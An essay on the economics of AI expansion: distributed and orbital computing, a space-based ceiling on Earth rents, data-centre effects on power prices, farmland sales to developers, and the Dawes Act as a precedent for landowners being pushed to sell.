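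Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips send updates to a central program that doesn't wait for slow ones, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that break down at realistic rates, sixteen loosely linked groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, while a single tightly linked system spent 40%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four American regions over ordinary internet links and matched the quality of training in one place. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes another experiment, which trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on supercomputers in Finland, Tennessee and the Netherlands.

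These models are tiny next to the best ones, which have trillions of parameters. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousand times less computing than the leading models, and that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing. *GeoPipe* (2025), a study of training across three data centres, also treats slow long-distance links as a serious performance problem. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus wherever they can get the power, and to spread out only for the largest projects. So the evidence indicates that AI training can be spread across a continent, and probably into low orbit if links improve. Extending it to other planets is speculation based on small experiments.

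Training is also the hardest AI work to spread across distant machines. But much of the computing in AI development now goes into having a model attempt problems and learning from its successes. Scattered machines can make the attempts, because it matters little if their version of the model is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes one such project, in which more than 800 machines around the internet made the attempts and used four times as much computing as the machines that did the training.

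Inference, the work of answering customers' questions, is even easier to spread out, since separate questions seldom need to share anything. A user would not notice the few milliseconds' delay to low orbit and might put up with the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon. AI companies have sold processing at half price to customers who will wait up to 24 hours. In that time, a signal could travel to Neptune and back, leaving about fifteen hours for the work.

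### What would move a cluster?

The economics of cities doesn't require a cluster of firms to be on Earth. Google's design for orbital computing puts dozens of satellites within about a kilometre of one another, close enough for fast laser links, and a larger cluster could grow around them. But each firm gains by being where the others already are, so a better site can stay empty for a long time.

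Suppose the AI economy in space is a thousandth the size of the one on Earth and cannot share in Earth's advantages. If each doubling in size adds 10% to productivity, an AI in space would have to cost 61% less to run than one on Earth to be worth as much to its owner. If each doubling adds 5%, it would have to cost 39% less. Once the space economy was an eighth of the size, those discounts would shrink to 25% and 14%. The move would therefore start late and then speed up. That is bad for people on Earth, because few companies would move until orbital data centres cost much less than those on the ground.

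These figures apply better to Mars than to low orbit, where AIs could share any of Earth's advantages that can be transmitted by signal. The figures also come from human cities, and AIs may gain less from being close together.

Economic clusters have moved before when transport changed. Scientific American's excerpt from *Triumph of the City* describes how New York grew from 60,000 people to 800,000 in the first half of the nineteenth century, partly because shipbuilders had learned to build much larger ships. These ships needed a hub, while small ones could sail directly between minor ports. A big reusable rocket or a lunar launcher might similarly turn one orbit or one crater into a hub.

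AI firms could also move together more easily than people can. One company may own millions of AIs and can relocate them with a single decision, without needing the agreement of workers and their families. Hanson suggests that em cities allot space by auction, with bidders able to specify how close they must be to particular neighbours. A group of firms could use the same kind of auction to move into orbit only if all of them went.

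Even then, cooling would count against space, because crowded computers are hard to cool in a vacuum. At 27°C, a city in space 15 kilometres across could radiate at most about 290 gigawatts. Henson's underwater community, only 600 metres across, would give off 540 gigawatts, because the sea carries heat away much faster than radiation does. Hotter radiators would help, but the densest clusters would still be easier to cool in cold water.

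### A small city and the land that powers it

Hanson's cities would take up so little land that humans might not mind them. He said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that ems (emulated human minds) would congregate in a few cities, "leaving the rest of Earth to humans, at least for a while." According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, he expects these cities to be near the poles and the sea, where cooling is cheap, and perhaps first in Norway.

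Rents in the centre of such a city would be extremely high. Human landowners there could become very rich, while tenants would have to leave. A reader of Hanson's blog compared this with a novel in which AIs outbid humans for real estate in the inner solar system rather than exiling them from it. If this happened only in a few places, humans priced out of them could live elsewhere, and the effect of AI demand on land prices there would matter more.

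However, a city depends on land outside its borders. Henson's community would cover 0.3 square kilometres. Supplying its 540 gigawatts with solar panels, at 40 watts per square metre, would take about 13,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Connecticut. About 2,200 such communities would release enough heat to reach the waste-heat limit. They would occupy less ground than Singapore, but their panels would cover 30 million square kilometres, the area of Africa.

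Nuclear power would need far less land. About 400,000 large reactors would give off the same amount of heat and fit on around 1% of the world's land, so farmers would keep most of their fields. Crowding AIs together therefore protects people from losing their land only if the energy comes from a compact source, and even then the planet would warm just as much. Hanson does not think the arrangement would last. Reason quotes him as saying that the economies descended from the em economy "could fill the Earth within a few objective decades."

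Latency is more favourable to people, because most of the computing, such as attempts at problems and overnight jobs, could move to orbit without losing much. Work that needs a dense cluster might stay on Earth. The benefit depends on how much of the energy use has to stay. If a tenth stays and the rest moves as soon as it can, Earth reaches the waste-heat limit a little over three doublings later than it otherwise would, or a little over three years later at one doubling a year. If a thousandth stays, the delay is ten doublings, or ten years.

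## How high could AI demand push the price of land and power on Earth?

AIs that stay on Earth will bid against people for land and power. The AIs' owners have no reason to pay more for a site on Earth than they save by not building in space, so the cost of building in space limits how far rents can rise. Depending on that cost, the limit could be too low for farmers to notice any effect, or more than two thousand times the rent American farmers pay today.

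### Ricardo's theory of rent

The reasoning goes back to the English economist David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (an old measure of volume) for the same labour and equipment. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent, because a farmer can take another field just as good. Once people need the 90-quarter land too, a farmer does equally well by using it for free or by paying ten quarters for the best land, so the owner of the best land can charge ten. When farmers start on the 80-quarter land, rent on the best land rises to twenty and owners of the 90-quarter land can charge ten.

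Rent therefore depends on the worst land in use. Ricardo concluded that high food prices cause high rents: "a rent is paid because corn is high". If every landlord gave up his rent, corn would cost the same, because farmers would still have to work the poorest fields.

That conclusion assumes that land has only one use. If a field could hold either wheat or solar panels, the farmer would have to match a power company's offer or lose the field, and this would raise the price of bread. AIs could price people out in this way even if they had no use for food.

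### The rent ceiling

Space is like a further grade of land, poor but almost endless. Suppose it yielded 40 quarters for the same effort. Farmers would still move down to land that yields 70, 60 and 50, but nobody would use land on Earth that yielded less than 40, and the rent on the best land could never exceed 60. John Stuart Mill made the general point in *Principles of Political Economy* that a thing cannot have a monopoly price if people can always get more of it by paying the cost of producing it.

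The rent ceiling is the highest price an Earth resource can fetch, set by the cost of a substitute obtained in space. For a hectare of land it is

$$R_{\max} = q\,(c_s + d - c_e)$$

Here $q$ is what the hectare produces in a year, $c_s$ is the cost of producing one unit in space, and $c_e$ is the cost of producing it on Earth, excluding land. The distance penalty, $d$, includes slower signals, equipment that goes unrepaired because nobody is there to fix it, and the productivity firms lose by working far apart. If $c_s + d$ is less than $c_e$, AI companies bid nothing and the land rents for whatever people will pay.

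The ceiling that space puts on rent lasts longer than the relief from better farming. In Ricardo's example, four equal investments in a farm yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain, which gives a rent of 60. A new technique adds 25 quarters to each yield, so three investments now feed the same number of people and the rent falls to 30. Ricardo expected the rent to recover once the population had grown. An AI population might grow that much within months, but it could not push rent above the ceiling while space still had free sites.

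The ceiling holds only if buyers can get as much of the substitute as they want at that price. If Earth fills up before industry in space is ready, orbital sites will be scarce too, and rents on the ground could rise to whatever the richest bidder can pay.

### A hectare of solar panels

Solar panels on good land supply about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so a hectare of them would supply 400 kilowatts, or about 3,500 megawatt-hours a year. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a fairly low wholesale price, that electricity would sell for about $105,000. American farmers pay about $400 a year on average to rent a hectare of cropland.

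Most of the $105,000 would pay for panels, batteries and power lines. If those cost $25 per megawatt-hour, $5 would be left, or about $17,500 a year for the hectare. A landowner could charge that much if power in orbit, including the penalty for distance, also cost $30 per megawatt-hour. Solar companies pay far less for land today because they can choose among many fields, as Ricardo's farmers could when good land was plentiful.

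The table gives the ceiling when orbital power costs half as much, the same, or ten times as much. The last column assumes that robots have made panels on the ground cheaper.

| Cost of orbital power per MWh | Most a hectare's electricity could sell for in a year | Rent ceiling if ground equipment costs $25 per MWh | Rent ceiling if it costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $53,000 | none | $17,500 |
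| $30 | $105,000 | $17,500 | $70,000 |
| $300 | $1,050,000 | $964,000 | $1,016,000 |

At $15, nobody would put new $25 panels on the ground, and the land would return to its farmland value. At $300, a landowner could charge about 2,400 times today's farm rent. Cheaper ground panels raise the ceiling on rent because they make each hectare a better alternative to orbit. Tenants gain only when the cost of working in space falls faster than the cost of working on the ground.

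Over five years of operation, the launch cost of an orbital data centre would come to about $620 per megawatt-hour at the Falcon 9 price and about $23 at $100 a kilogram, not counting the hardware. Launch is now so expensive that the option of moving to orbit does almost nothing to hold down rents on Earth, but a successful Starship could greatly lower the ceiling on those rents.

High rents would affect people mainly through food prices. An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes, so a rent of $17,500 per hectare would add $5 to the cost of each kilogram, which now sells for around 25 cents. Someone who lived on wheat alone would eat about 250 kilograms a year and pay $1,250 of that rent. At $964,000 per hectare, the rent for the same diet would be about $69,000.

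Nobody would have to pay that much, because farmed food has a substitute. Companies already grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food energy, one person's diet would take about 10 megawatt-hours a year. That electricity would cost $300 at $30 per megawatt-hour and $3,000 at $300 per megawatt-hour, plus the cost of the equipment. Most people in rich countries could afford $3,000, but the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day could not.

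### Which resources could space replace?

| Resource | Possible substitute | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | Computers in orbit | Well, since only the results have to come down |
| Bulk metals | Asteroids and the Moon | Well for building in space, poorly for use on Earth |
| Farmland | Food made with electricity | Badly so far |
| Fresh water | Desalinated seawater | Well enough for drinking, badly for irrigation |
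| Living nature | None | Not at all |
| Land close to people | Low orbit, for messages only | Badly |

Whether asteroid metal could compete on Earth depends on the metal's price. If it cost $100 a kilogram to bring metal to the ground, asteroid mines could compete in platinum, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram. Copper sells for roughly $10 a kilogram, so its price could rise about tenfold before asteroid copper was worth importing. Builders in space would still use asteroid metal there, and would then stop bidding for ore mined on Earth.

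The ceiling on the price of water also depends on the price of electricity. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, which would cost about a dollar at $300 per megawatt-hour. A family could afford that for drinking and washing, but a rice farmer could not, because growing a tonne of rice takes well over a thousand cubic metres.

AI bids for a resource on Earth depend mostly on whether AIs can use a substitute from space. A company that wants a paddy field only as a site for solar panels will lose interest once orbital power is cheaper. Cheap orbital power would therefore protect farmland from these bids, even though space cannot replace farmland for feeding people. Rainforest already has some protection because its clouds make it a poor place for solar panels, but this does not protect it from companies that want ore underneath it.

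AI companies would keep bidding for things available only on Earth. A company that sells robot nursing or repairs needs premises near its customers, so it would compete with tenants for buildings in Mumbai however cheap operating in orbit became. But this demand is limited by what customers can afford, so it could not double every year as demand for computing might.

### Heat that nobody owns

Ricardo noticed that air and water earn no rent because their supply is unlimited. He wrote that they would earn rent as land does if people could own them and each quality existed only in moderate amounts. The waste-heat limit makes Earth's capacity to absorb heat scarce, but no one owns that capacity, so no one can charge for it.

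The right to release heat on Earth could become very valuable. Suppose that power in orbit cost $15 per megawatt-hour more than power from reactors on the ground, and that governments sold permits to release heat up to the limit. A reactor releases about three megawatt-hours of heat for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so a reactor company would pay up to $5 per megawatt-hour of heat. Permits for the whole limit would bring in about $53 trillion a year, nearly half of the world's present annual output, or about $6,400 per person.

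Without permits, whoever builds the reactors keeps the money and everyone shares the warming. A reactor on the ground seems cheaper to the builder than a satellite because the price of its electricity leaves out the damage done by its heat, so the company stays on Earth after moving to orbit has become worthwhile for the world as a whole. A market in land cannot correct this, because 400,000 reactors would occupy so little land that their owners could pay almost any rent.

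### Models of competition for fixed resources

Whether rents get near the ceiling depends on how many AIs bid for land. In a 2017 paper on AI and inequality, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether machines that compete with people for scarce resources could bring back Malthusian conditions. Epoch AI's argument that wages could fall below subsistence has the same structure. It assumes that land is fixed, that technical progress eventually ends, and that employers pay workers what the last worker adds to output.

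Epoch AI also describes an equipment shortage that could come much earlier. Factories can make computers faster than railways or power lines can be built. If AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need, each adds little to output, so wages fall and the owners of the existing equipment collect the gains. Unlike a shortage of land, this shortage would end once builders caught up.

In the first section, the number of AIs grew a thousandfold by assumption. In practice, investors would choose it. Let $X$ be the combined quantity of AI workers and machines, and let land's share of income be a tenth:

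$$Y = A X^{0.9} W^{0.1}$$

Investors add to $X$ until the last unit earns only $r$, the return they require. That happens when $X = W(0.9A/r)^{10}$, so both $X$ and the rent of each hectare rise with the tenth power of technology, $A$. If $A$ doubles, rent rises about a thousandfold. The wage of anyone an AI can replace does not change, because investors respond to each improvement by adding AIs until the return falls back to $r$. In this model, landowners eventually receive the whole benefit of better technology.

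A ceiling on rent changes that outcome. For a given level of technology, competition keeps $w^{0.9}R^{0.1}$ constant, where $w$ is the wage and $R$ the rent, so a lower rent leaves more for workers. If cheap sites in space held rent to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, wages would be about 29% higher for as long as free sites lasted. Cheap sites in space would therefore do much more to make land affordable than to raise wages.

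These results depend heavily on land's share of income staying at a tenth. If AI companies can easily replace land with better chips and more efficient panels, the share will shrink, as it did in England when industry outgrew farming. If they cannot, the share will grow as land becomes scarcer, and rents will rise faster than in the model. Nobody has data on how easily an economy of AIs could do without land.

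Economists who expect wages to collapse can still be optimistic about living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off, because people also have income from investments. Barnett also wrote Epoch AI's article on wages, so the forecasts for wages and living standards are meant to be compatible. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) warns that if an economy grew astronomically in virtual goods while food remained limited and other buyers wanted the same land, an income that was a tiny share of the total would buy very little, and most people might not survive. It cites the role of biofuels in recent famines.

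The disagreement is largely about what a small share of a huge economy can buy. An investment income of $10,000 a year would cover a $3,000 annual diet three times over and a $300 one more than thirty times over, so the optimists would be right about anyone who had that income. Someone with no investments would need welfare or charity even if food cost only $300 a year.

### What data centres have done to prices so far

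American data centres used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as five years earlier. They are a small early test of how competition from computers affects household electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. The paper uses a statistical method meant to separate the effect of data centres from other reasons why prices differ between places.

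Watten explained the result to Rogelberg (2026) in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so selling more electricity spreads that cost over more units. He added that prices could rise if utilities built for data centres that never arrived, and he and his co-authors warn that a supply shortage could reverse the effect.

Supply had tightened by 2025, and studies that include that year mostly find price increases. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports an estimate by Cornell University researchers that data centres raised wholesale prices by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas. New York, with fewer data centres, saw no significant change. The effect on household bills was smaller. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on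 industrial and household power prices* describes a working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania that covers 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025. The paper attributes to new data centres about 4% of the rise in household prices, or 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices.

The clearest price increase is in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand peaks. Prices in those auctions rose by roughly 1,000% in two years to a record $333 per megawatt-day in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*, and were still $325 in July 2026. PJM's independent monitor estimates that data centres have cost PJM customers about $29 billion over two years, according to NPR's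 *AI data centers* (2026). By another estimate, customers in Maryland pay $168 to $216 more a year, mainly because of data centres.

Other reviews play down the role of data centres, though the two best known received industry funding. The Data Center Coalition commissioned a report from the consulting firm E3, which found no historical evidence that data centres were driving up household electricity costs, according to the coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026). But E3 attributed about half of the recent rise in PJM's auction prices to data centres. A Columbia University review, supported by Google.org, puts more weight on ageing equipment, fuel prices and preparation for extreme weather, according to T&D World's *Columbia Study*.

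These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. When a grid has spare capacity, a new data centre helps pay for the grid. When that capacity runs out, the next unit of power comes from a more expensive source, which sets the wholesale price for everyone, just as the worst land in use sets the price of corn in Ricardo's theory of rent. An AI population that doubled every year would use up spare capacity almost at once, so the results for 2025 are a better guide to the future than the earlier ones.

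Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the effect of building all 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and charges for new power lines cause the rest. Without any new plants or lines, the shortfall would be about a tenth of the power supplied. Unmet demand also depends heavily on where the data centres are built. Five extra gigawatts near Houston would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over a season, while the same load at Childress, in a thinly connected part of north Texas, would leave 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet.

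Data centres have raised land prices much more in some places than in others. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster, developers have paid over $2 million an acre, more than 300 times the average price of American cropland. They are paying for nearby cables and substations, which few fields have. AI has put little pressure on farmland in general because it still needs so little of it. Solar panels to power all the world's data centres in 2024 would have covered about 1,250 square kilometres, less than a ten-thousandth of the world's cropland. After ten doublings, they would cover an area equal to 8% of it, and after thirteen, 64%. Panels would go into deserts first. But if they spread to farmland, farmers might see almost no effect for most of the growth and then lose most of their remaining land in about three doublings.

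Governments have mostly responded by deciding who pays. The Cornell researchers found that data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion spent on the grid on their behalf in 2025 (Kantra, *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*). The usual formulas divide costs by past consumption, which is zero for a data centre that has not been built yet. Six states have recently set special terms for very large users, and in March 2026 seven AI and technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades they need.

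The Texas model suggests that household costs depend more on power plants than on power lines. Making data centres pay for all the new lines would remove at most a third of the increase in household costs. Building new gas plants beside the data centres would cut the increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Rules requiring such plants work by adding to supply, so they can hold prices down only while there is room on Earth for more power plants.

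## Would humans sell what they own?

Rising rents hurt tenants but make landowners rich. Humans who own land could therefore come out of an AI boom with far more money and much less land. This wouldn't require theft, because AI companies could offer prices that few owners would refuse, and some who refused might later have to sell to pay taxes or debts.

### A family's choice

Suppose a family owns a 60-hectare farm that earns them $60,000 a year, including pay for their own work. An AI company wants the land for solar panels, and power in orbit costs $30 per megawatt-hour, so the rent ceiling is $17,500 a hectare. The farm would rent for $1.05 million a year. A buyer who wanted a 5% return after paying a 1% property tax would offer $17,500 divided by 0.06, or about $292,000 a hectare, for a total of $17.5 million. Invested at 5%, that would earn the family $875,000 a year, nearly fifteen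 times what they earned from farming. They would refuse only if living there was worth more than $815,000 a year to them.

The family could also lease the land and keep the title. The rent minus the property tax is $875,000 a year, the same income they would get from selling, and they would get the land back when the lease ended. A lease wouldn't help people who buy bread, since solar panels would replace wheat on the field either way. But it matters a great deal to the family's heirs. If the family sold, spent the $875,000 every year, and rents later rose tenfold, their $17.5 million would buy back only six of the sixty hectares.

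A buyer who expected the land's value to rise would have paid more for it. But sellers lose out when the buyer knows more about what the land will be worth, which is likely when an AI company buys from a farmer.

### Owners who would rather stay

Even if the family refuses, the offer raises the market value of their farm and so their property tax, which would be $175,000 a year, nearly three times what they earn. To pay it, they would have to lease ten hectares to the company. In general, the share of the land an owner has to lease is

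$$f = \frac{t}{r + t - g}$$

where $t$ is the tax rate, $r$ the return that buyers want and $g$ the yearly growth in rent that they expect. With no growth, the share is one-sixth, however high rents are. If buyers expect rents to grow by 4% a year, the price rises to $875,000 a hectare and the family has to lease half the farm, because the tax is due now on rent that will arrive later. If buyers expected rents to grow almost as fast as their other investments, the tax would take nearly all the rent. Families with shares in AI companies could pay out of those instead, as long as the shares rose as fast as land.

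A family that borrows to pay the tax may later have to sell the farm to repay the loan. Inheritance also leads to sales, because in most American states a single co-owner of inherited land can ask a court to order a sale if the land cannot be divided fairly. If eight great-grandchildren inherit a farm and each independently has a 20% chance of wanting to sell, the chance that at least one wants to is 83%.

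Barchart's *Is Farm Land a Commodity or Family Heirloom?* doubts, for a similar reason, that today's refusals to sell will last. Many farmers' children want better-paid work elsewhere, so the column predicts that the land will go to corporate farms, which could then sell it to the developers whose offers the parents rejected. This is only one columnist's opinion, but the law makes it plausible, since each generation gets a new chance to sell and no generation can undo a sale.

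### Farmland and data centres in 2025–26

Data-centre developers have already asked American farmers to sell their land. Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026) reports that a family received $10.2 million for land with a fair market value of $590,000, and that developers spent at least $125 million on more than 1,500 acres around the project.

The largest sale described in detail took place in Salem Township, Pennsylvania, where 96 families sold about 1,700 acres to one developer for $586 million. Hindustan Times' *The Americans Striking It Rich in the Data-Center Buildout*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a couple left in debt by a failed expansion of their hog farm. They sold 89 acres for more than $22 million, paid off the debt and are building a house. Some owners held out at first because they were attached to the land or distrusted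 the buyers, but fewer did so once the price was definite. Some families had to sort out relatives' overlapping claims to the land.

| Place | Acres | Offer per acre | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 173 | $59,000 | Sold |
| Salem Township, Pennsylvania | 1,700 | $330,000 on average | 96 families sold |
| Mason County, Kentucky | 534 | $48,000–60,000 | Mother and daughter refused; others sold |
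| Raudabaugh farm, Pennsylvania | 261 | $60,000 | Refused; owner took $7,200 an acre to protect the land |

The best-known refusals are in Mason County, Kentucky, where Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare turned down about eight to ten times the local price of farmland (Gioino, 2026, *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*). Bare did sign a contract but soon pulled out. She had signed partly because she feared that the company would use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use in return for compensation.

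The refusals did not stop the project. The company bought from other owners, and the planning commission approved rezoning for more than 2,000 acres, so the data centre would stand next to the Huddleston farm instead of on it. LEX 18's *Mason County mother, daughter reject millions as data center land dispute continues* reports that the county has raised the minimum distance between data centres and homes from 500 to 750 feet, but this does little for someone who wanted to stay in farming country.

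Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* (2026) lists other refusals, including bids of $15 million in Pennsylvania and $80 million in Wisconsin. One of Huddleston's neighbours refused to sell even when told he could name any price. These cases show that some people will not sell for any sum a developer has offered so far. They do not show how common such people are, because farmers who accept a fortune usually don't make the news as those who refuse one do. Developers can also often use another farm, so a few refusals affect where a data centre goes more than whether it gets built.

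Early sellers have often received a small fraction of what the land was worth to its final user. Jacobs, in *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land*, reports that Amazon paid $270 million for a tract in Georgia that the seller, a developer, had bought for $4 million the year before. Buyers often hide their identity, and in Kentucky owners had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to learn more. The Salem Township families did much better by selling together, though their land was also worth more because it already had power lines and a substation nearby.

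Data-centre sales involve very little land. Jacobs estimates that new sites will need about 40,000 acres worldwide over five years, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world's cropland. But the sales show how owners behave when offered many times the farm value of their land, and millions of owners might get such offers if AI companies wanted farmland for solar panels.

### What the Dawes Act did

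Native Americans lost much of their land under a law that gave them private titles to it. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations that tribes had held in common into plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres, for individuals and families. The federal government kept legal title to each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and no state could tax it. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

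Individual owners' decisions to sell account for less than half of that loss. About 60 million acres were "surplus" land left over after allotment, which tribes ceded or sold to the government for settlers and companies. *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, from a course by the US emergency agency FEMA, notes that tribes were paid for some of this land, while the government opened other parts to homesteaders without payment. Another 27 million acres, or 30% of the loss, were lost under later laws that let heirs sell inherited plots and let officials end the trust early.

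Reservations also lost land for reasons other than allotment. The historian E. A. Schwartz found, in NADP's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), that reservations that had not been allotted by 1904 had lost more than 37% of their land since 1887.

The 27 million acres are the closest parallel to humans selling what they own, and many of those sales were only formally voluntary. The Burke Act of 1906 let the government give an owner full title, through a document called a fee patent, before the 25 years were over. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, and the state could tax it. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen 2025) reports that the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, issued more than 32,000 of these patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. It forced about 10,000 of them on people who had not agreed.

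Owners who had little cash often mortgaged their land to pay the tax, fell behind on the mortgage, and then sold the land or lost it in a tax sale. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928, "We didn't have the money so had to sell our land." By 1908, the Indian Office had found that 60% of the people with fee patents had lost their land. On the Omaha reservation, where a government commission gave patents even to people who protested, the tribe lost 95% of its land.

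Many plots were also useless for farming. Schwartz studied 28 reservations and agencies where the government had allotted more land than could be ploughed, about three times as much in total. The area farmed there fell by more than a sixth between 1887 and 1904. The owner of a plot that couldn't be farmed had little reason to keep it and often had nothing else to sell.

Three Coeur d'Alene landowners refused to pay the tax, and in 1923 a federal court ruled that their freedom from taxation was a property right the government could not take without their consent. The Indian Office then treated anyone who had accepted a patent and mortgaged or sold the land as having consented, so the ruling did not help most of the people who had lost their land.

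The Native owners had little money, dealt with officials who sometimes worked with land agents to cheat them, and often sold for too little, whereas the Salem Township families had lawyers and received prices far above what they had thought possible. The tax is the part of the Dawes Act's history that would carry over to an AI economy. Even without fraud or hostility, it could push out people whose land was worth far more than they earned from it.

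### One fair sale and many

On an optimistic view, a fair sale leaves the seller better off, because the seller could have refused. More than three-quarters of the Salem Township sellers are staying within 25 miles of the site, according to the developer who organised the deal, and many are buying more land there. Sellers can also buy assets in space. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth, so shares in companies that collect it could become worth far more than any farm. Selling some land is also prudent for an owner with no other wealth, because land prices would fall if power in orbit became cheap.

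This argument holds only if the owner of a share in an asteroid mine can collect the profits. A farmer can see who is using her field, but she has to rely on a company and a court to receive income from the mine.

The pessimistic judgement concerns the combined effect of many sales. Suppose twenty farming families live in a valley. The least attached would leave for $5 million, the next for $5.2 million, and so on up to $8.8 million. A developer offers each family $5 million, and only the first accepts. But each sale brings more noise and leaves fewer neighbours, which lowers the price every remaining family would accept by $300,000. The second family would now accept $4.9 million, so it sells. The third would then accept $4.8 million, and so on until everyone has sold. The families receive $100 million for farms that were worth $138 million to them before any sales. Each family gained by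 selling when it did, but nineteen of the twenty would have been better off if nobody had sold.

If the site was worth $150 million to the developer, a higher price could still have made the sale good for everyone. The families would have got that price only by bargaining together or by having a vote on whether anyone could build.

Some people affected by a sale have no part in it. Tenants lose their homes or fields and receive none of the money, and the sellers' descendants inherit whatever is left of it. Stephanie Black, who is fighting a proposed data centre near Salem Township, told the Wall Street Journal that she knows three people who moved to her town to get away from the one in Salem Township.

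A community that sells its land can also lose its power to govern itself. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation notes that after allotment, tribes' authority was limited to land still in trust, while outsiders owned large parts of many reservations. If AI companies came to own most of a county, they would pay most of its taxes, and its elected officials would find it hard to turn them away.

The optimistic judgement is mostly about sellers and the pessimistic one is mostly about everybody else, so they conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict over whether money can replace land. It can if people want an income and a comfortable house, and if places like the one they left are still for sale. Such places were for sale in Pennsylvania in 2026, when sellers could buy another farm half an hour's drive away. That would no longer be the case if owners everywhere were selling to the same kind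 of buyer.

### Protections and what they cost

A conservation easement permanently restricts what current and future owners may build on a piece of land. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* reports that Mervin Raudabaugh rejected about $15.7 million for his 261 acres and sold an easement to a voter-backed preservation programme for $1.9 million. He can still farm the land or sell it to another farmer, so protecting it cost him somewhat less than the $13.8 million difference. Few people would give up that much. Easements are much cheaper before developers arrive, when the right to build is worth little, so a government that wanted to protect farmland this way would do best to buy them early.

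Land is better protected when its owners cannot sell it. In 1934 Congress ended the allotment of reservation land and kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely, though land could still leave the trust if an owner asked or a non-Native heir inherited it. The trust also restricts owners. They need federal approval to sell or lease, and banks are reluctant to lend against land they cannot seize. Ownership also splits with each inheritance. If each owner leaves their share to three children, a plot has 243 owners after five generations, and getting them to agree on how to use it can be nearly impossible.

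In a community land trust, a non-profit organisation owns the land permanently and leases it to residents at low rents. Residents can stay however high land prices rise, but in return they give up most of the gain. The organisation's board would also have to keep refusing offers that could make all its residents rich.

Zoning protects a whole area at once, so it can prevent the chain of sales in the valley, but it also prevents willing owners from selling. It moves some projects elsewhere instead of stopping them. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* describes a landowner who made this argument about a blocked $6.3 billion project, amid moratoriums in about 500 jurisdictions. Local rules can also fail. Gioino reports that residents of Saline Township, Michigan, voted down a data centre, but construction began weeks later.

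Capping property taxes is the cheapest way to protect an owner who wants to stay. Nearly every American state already taxes farmland on its value for farming instead of its market price. At Mason County's $6,000 an acre, the invented family's farm would be worth about $900,000, and a 1% tax would cost them $9,000 a year instead of $175,000. Other taxpayers would have to make up the difference, even though the family's land would be worth millions on the market.

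These protections last only as long as governments uphold them. In 1887 the US Congress promised that Native owners' land could not be taxed or sold for 25 years, but in 1906 it let officials end that period early. As offers for protected land rose, so would the pressure to change the rules. Protecting some land would also leave less available to everyone else, so AI companies would bid more for the unprotected land, and tenants there would pay more until rents reached the ceiling set by the cost of using space instead.

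### How cheap space would change the offers

If power in orbit cost $15 per megawatt-hour and ground equipment still cost $25, solar companies would have no use for the family's land. The offer would fall from $17.5 million to about $900,000, the price another farmer would pay. If power in orbit cost $300 per megawatt-hour, the same formula would give an offer of $964 million. So whether most owners sell may depend more on the cost of working in space than on how attached they are to their land.

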